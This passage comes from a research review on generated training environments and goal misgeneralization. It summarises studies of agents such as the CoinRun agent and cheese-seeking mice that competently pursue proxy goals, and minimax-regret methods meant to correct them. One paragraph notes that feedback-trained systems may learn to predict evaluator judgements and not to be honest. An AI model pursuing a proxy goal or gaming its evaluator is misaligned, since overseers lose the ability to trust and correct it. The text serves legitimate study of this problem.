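A stricter test is whether an agent can act in a world where it has never trained. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent, built around a large pretrained model, that follows instructions in three-dimensional games. It could complete complex tasks in unfamiliar worlds, including photorealistic ones generated by another model, Genie 3. It could also improve in these worlds by learning only from its own experience. One weakness was that it kept only a short memory of what it had done, because it had to respond quickly.

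These results come closer to showing a generalist in the strongest sense than COvolve's maze scores do, because the worlds differed in appearance and content as well as layout. But such an agent starts with a pretrained model's knowledge of objects and places, so its success in new worlds can't be attributed to its training environments alone.

*AgentGarten* (2026) shows how large a head start this knowledge can give. Its worlds are programs that track every object, and a video model turns their geometry into the images the agents see. After each round, pretrained agents write a playbook of what they have learned, which the next round's agents inherit and revise. In hide-and-seek, they began using ramps and building shelters within a handful of games. Baker and colleagues' agents, which started with random networks, needed about 25 million games before they built forts.

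Both sets of agents ended up with similar tactics, but the pretrained ones probably already knew that ramps are for climbing and walls block the view, and mainly had to work out how to use this knowledge with their controls. Agents with playbooks also improved over successive rounds in several other worlds. They practised in each of those worlds, so the improvement shows that the learning method works in several worlds, but not that a playbook from one world helps in another.

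### How much comes from pre-training

To measure what co-evolution adds, researchers need to keep the pretrained model the same and change only whether the environment adapts. Most published comparisons change something else, or several things at once.

| System | Comparison | Result | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COvolve | GPT-5.2 writes policies for the hardest level directly | Consistently fails | No easier levels first |
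| COvolve | GPT-4.1 replaces GPT-5.2 | Simpler levels and weaker policies | Pretrained model |
| COvolve | Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0% on harder maze levels | Pretrained model, curriculum and type of policy |
| SEAgent | Two older training methods with the same task writer | 21.8%, against 32.2% for SEAgent's specialists | Judging and training method |
| GenEnv | Task writer produces new tasks but never learns | GenEnv does 12.3% better | Whether the task writer adapts |
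| GenEnv | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 3.3 times as much data in advance | 0.438, against 0.458 for GenEnv | Adaptation, amount of data and its author |

Guo and colleagues' comparison with an untrained task writer is the cleanest, because both versions give the agent fresh tasks throughout, from models that started out the same, and only one task writer learns to match the agent's ability. The result supports co-evolution, but training on generated tasks of any kind seems to account for most of the improvement. The original model scored only 7% on the BFCL function-calling tasks used in the test. The agent whose task writer wasn't trained scored about 41% if the reported 12.3% is a relative difference, or about 34% if it means percentage points. The test covers only one benchmark, so it doesn't show how much the task writer's adaptation added to the agent's breadth.

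Like direct training on POET's late courses, direct attempts at COvolve's hardest level failed, even though GPT-5.2 had the same knowledge as in the full system. This shows that the model needed easier levels first, but a fixed series of increasingly hard levels might have worked just as well as one that adapted to the policies. One could test this by recording all the levels from one COvolve run and giving them in the same order to a second series of policies, which would have no influence on the levels.

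Adaptive tasks can also be useless without an accurate judge of the agent's attempts. When Sun and colleagues used a general-purpose model as the judge, reinforcement learning lowered the VS Code specialist's success rate from 13.0% to 11.6%. The same kind of training raised it to 34.8% when they used a judge model they had trained for the purpose.

Pre-training contributes most where an agent is already good before the first generated task. The model in GenEnv answered 68% of the Bamboogle questions at the start and 76% at the end. On ALFWorld it started at 14.2%, so much more of the final score came from later training. COvolve's best maze policy can't be split into what came from pre-training and what came later, but its central idea, A*, is a textbook algorithm that GPT-5.2 would have known from its training data. The harder mazes added the handling of keys and doors around that algorithm.

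Pre-training also makes a held-out test less informative. Sygkounas and colleagues kept the three standard mazes out of the co-evolution, but the mazes belong to a public benchmark, and GPT-5.2, which wrote the policies, may well have read the mazes' code and programs that solve them. An XLand agent could not have had this advantage because it started with random weights.

Researchers could avoid the problem by testing on environments written after the model's pre-training ended, but they would still need to know how different those environments are from the training ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* reports that researchers have good methods for checking whether a generated environment works correctly, but far fewer for measuring how diverse a collection of environments is. Without such a measure, they could not tell whether a thousand generated environments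 were small variations on a few that the model had already learned.

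## Cheese in the corner: broad skill with the wrong fixed goal

Even a large, diverse collection of environments can leave out the one kind of variation that matters. Suppose a simulated mouse trains in many randomly generated mazes and gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the same corner. The mouse becomes good at finding its way through mazes it has never seen. If someone then moves the cheese, the mouse still runs to the corner, because it has learned the wrong goal.

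In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such a mouse and several similar agents. One agent played CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end of the level.

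This is an example of goal misgeneralization. The agent behaves as if it had a proxy goal, such as moving right, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine. They tested this in a small grid where they could calculate the probability of each. An agent that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

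The distinction matters because broader skill can make a wrong goal more harmful. An incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, whereas a competent one can use its skills to bring about outcomes nobody wanted.

### Colours, keys and bad company

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice depended on the mouse's own tendencies.

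In another maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

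In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and stressed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In one example, an agent that had learned alongside an expert later followed an "anti-expert" that did the task wrongly, even though the agent received negative rewards for doing so. The researchers chose many of their examples to show that the failure is possible, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

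It can also be hard to say which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had a policy that chose its actions and a value function that predicted its future reward. The value function predicted the most reward near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. Its actions fitted the goal of moving right, although its predictions fitted the goal of reaching the wall.

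More varied training helped when it varied the position of the goal. The CoinRun agent did much better when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In the maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region at the corner. The mouse improved as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

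Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when an agent can get away with the wrong goal. Let U(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ under the true goal, and Ũ(π, θ) its expected return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

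{policies that maximise Ũ(π, θ)} ⊆ {policies that maximise U(π, θ)}

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one of the best policies for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese. But if walls surround the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns nothing.

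The definition is deliberately one-sided. It covers only whether pursuing the proxy can lower the agent's true reward, not whether pursuing the true goal would lower its proxy reward. If a mouse is already perfect at reaching the corner, training on any number of non-distinguishing mazes gives it no incentive to change.

### Average return and largest regret

Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing. Every maze is solvable, time doesn't matter, and a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The table compares three invented mice.

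| | Cheese in the corner (99% of mazes) | Cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled cheese-seeker | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clumsy cheese-seeker | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Corner-seeker | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The corner-seeker's average return is only 0.01 below the best possible and higher than that of the clumsy mouse, which has the right goal. Selecting by average return would therefore favour the wrong goal. An adversary that looks for the highest regret (the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own) will pick a maze with the cheese outside the corner, where the corner-seeker's regret is 1, far above the clumsy mouse's highest regret.

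Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved general versions of both halves of this example. They assume that training may stop at any policy whose score is within a small distance ε of the best. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment.

The first theorem concerns average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that training could accept even though, after deployment, it pursues the proxy as well as possible and falls more than βC short of the best true return. The proof follows the corner-seeker. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so

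average return ≥ best average return − α ≥ best average return − ε

In the example, α and ε are both 0.01. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse's average return drops from 0.99 to 0. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a mouse. Whether training actually produces one depends on what is easiest for the network to learn.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Every policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible satisfies

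return after deployment ≥ best possible return after deployment − ε

for any mixture of the levels that the adversary could choose from. The agent is assumed to see the whole level, so a perfect policy could be optimal on each one, and the smallest possible largest regret is zero. An accepted policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and its average regret over any mixture can't be higher. Nobody needs to know in advance what the proxy goal is. If the adversary sometimes misses the worst level, and so underestimates the largest regret by up to η, the shortfall can grow to ε + η.

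Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return on every mixture of levels is also within ε of the minimax regret optimum. But the guarantee covers only behaviour on those levels, so a mouse that always finds the cheese in them might still do something else in a kind of maze that the adversary could not choose.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. In Beukman and colleagues' T-shaped mazes, where the agent can only guess, regret can't fall below 1, but in ordinary mazes it could fall to zero. The theorem for partly hidden levels adds this difference to ε, which leaves no useful guarantee for an agent deployed in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement similar to ReMiDi.

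### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds modelled on Langosco and colleagues' mazes. Each level was a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of its squares, and the agent could see the whole grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly what share agents trained with domain randomization needed to learn the intended goal.

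| World | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

The study compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods: ACCEL and the version of PLR that trains only on replayed levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could multiply the rare distinguishing levels only after it had found some.

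Both methods used two estimates of regret. The practical one was the highest return any run had achieved on the level minus the agent's current average return. The other replaced the highest recorded return with the true maximum, which a program calculated from the map. In Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Such a calculation is rarely possible in real applications, but it shows what the methods could do with better information.

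In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the calculated maximum did well in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000 generated levels. With one exception, the regret-based methods trained their agents on a higher share of distinguishing levels than the generator produced, as the theory predicts.

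The agents that failed kept their skills. They still did well on the usual levels, and on distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Even the more successful training produced some mice that missed the cheese on a few squares when the researchers moved it to each of 122 squares in a single maze.

Longer training partly made up for the lack of better levels. Most agents in the mouse worlds trained for 200 million steps. When 0.1% of levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing levels, agents trained with domain randomization gradually overcame the wrong goal as training continued beyond 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, these agents performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

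The thresholds depend on details of each world. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers showed the network the dish's position in six layers of the image and the cheese's position in only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When each had one layer, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Extra dish layers made domain randomization much more prone to failure but hardly affected the regret-based methods. So 1% and 10% are not general safety margins, although regret-based training seems less sensitive to which feature the network learns first.

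Choosing levels by lowest return instead of highest regret failed completely, as it had with Dennis and colleagues' hopping robot. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes the return-minimising adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the usual generator. The agents did badly even on levels with the cheese in the corner.

### When ACCEL did worse than random levels

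The exception was Keys and Chests with the practical estimate of regret, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization and its adversary did not favour distinguishing levels. ACCEL succeeded in the same world when it used the calculated maximum, so the problem was the estimate, not the aim of reducing regret.

The practical estimate of regret can be high only if some earlier run did well on the level. In a maze with ten keys and only three chests, an agent seldom achieves a high return by luck, so the highest recorded return stays low and the agent seems to have little left to learn. Mead and colleagues describe the same weakness in maximum Monte Carlo, a closely related estimate. ACCEL's ability to copy and edit levels probably made the problem worse, because it could fill its collection with variations on the wrong levels.

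Mead and colleagues base their own estimate on the highest return the agent expected during a run. This should in principle suit the corner-seeking mouse, which expects a reward in the corner and finds nothing there. But they also ignore levels the agent has never solved, which could exclude the mazes where a corner-seeker always fails. Their key-and-door mazes don't test for a wrong goal.

### Reachable levels and correct rewards

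Minimax regret can correct a wrong goal only if training can include levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this by changing how ACCEL edits levels. When an edit could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL produced levels that exposed the wrong goal, and its agents learned the right one, even if the generator never supplied such levels. When each edit put the cheese back in the corner with the same high probability as the generator, ACCEL did worse than in the main experiments.

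Generating such levels doesn't help if a filter then discards them. A corner-seeking mouse would get almost no reward in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so filters like those in POET and XLand might discard the maze as too hard. This follows from the filters' rules, but the grid-world experiments did not test it. A filter that used an accurate estimate of regret would keep the maze, because another policy could have reached the cheese.

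The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels. People may design a reward for ordinary situations and make mistakes in unusual ones, which are where the two goals call for different behavior. An adversary that searches for high regret would then train the agent hardest on those mistakes.

Sometimes both requirements fail together. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. It applies this to systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback, which may learn to predict the evaluator's judgements instead of learning to be honest, even if every judgement during training was correct. To distinguish these goals, training would need a case that the evaluator gets wrong, but the evaluator would then reward the wrong answer. More varied tasks would not solve this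 without a better source of feedback. When no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

### Goals left over from earlier training

No direct replication of the minimax regret experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the closest extension, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents acquire and how long they keep them.

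Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in random eight-by-eight mazes. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, producing another 96. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

Most agents had surprisingly consistent preferences, although they had never had to choose between two objects during training. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' mouse had mostly followed colour. It is therefore hard to know in advance which feature an agent will treat as its goal.

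Agents also kept their goals from the first stage after the second, even when the second object shared no feature with the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring might keep pursuing red things and show little preference for rings.

Brown and Young could predict much of this from a simple model of how training changes the value of each colour and shape. A version that used only the last stage did worse. One that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so what an agent trained on seems to matter more than the order. The evidence comes from one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each training history.

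These results might bear on curricula that begin with simple levels. If the cheese is in the corner of every early maze, the mouse may still be drawn to the corner when later mazes put the cheese elsewhere. But Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward, whereas a curriculum like ACCEL's keeps the reward and changes the levels. Choosing levels for high regret would also keep penalising the old habit, which the second stage of Brown and Young's training did not necessarily do.

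### What ties an agent to one goal

Three conditions, some better supported by evidence than others, seem to make an agent adapt to one fixed goal, intended or not: every environment has the same reward, some proxy nearly always accompanies that reward, and the agent receives no description of its goal.

The role of the proxy has the most direct support. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the share of levels in which the proxy and the true goal differed, while keeping the reward and training method the same, and the agents' apparent goal changed with it. Langosco and colleagues found the same with the coin. In the experiment with the dish layers, how easily the agent could notice the proxy also mattered. All this evidence comes from small simulated worlds where the researchers chose the proxy in advance.

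The effect of a shared reward is mostly inferred. POET's walkers all earned points for moving forward, and the mice were always rewarded for cheese. An agent with such a reward never has to find out what it should be trying to do, so one built-in goal is enough. But neither team compared mice that shared a reward with mice whose reward varied from maze to maze. Brown and Young's two-stage agents come closest to this comparison because their reward changed once. Many of them ended up with a mixture of old and new preferences.

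The case for giving the agent its goal as an input is also indirect. XLand's agent could switch to a new goal mid-episode, which a mouse without that input can't do. But XLand differed from the mouse worlds in almost every other respect, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of the input. A stated goal might not be enough, because if "find the cheese" always came with cheese in the corner, the mouse could learn that "cheese" means "go to the corner". A direct test would train mice with and without instructions on the same mazes, vary which object the instructions name, and then move the cheese.
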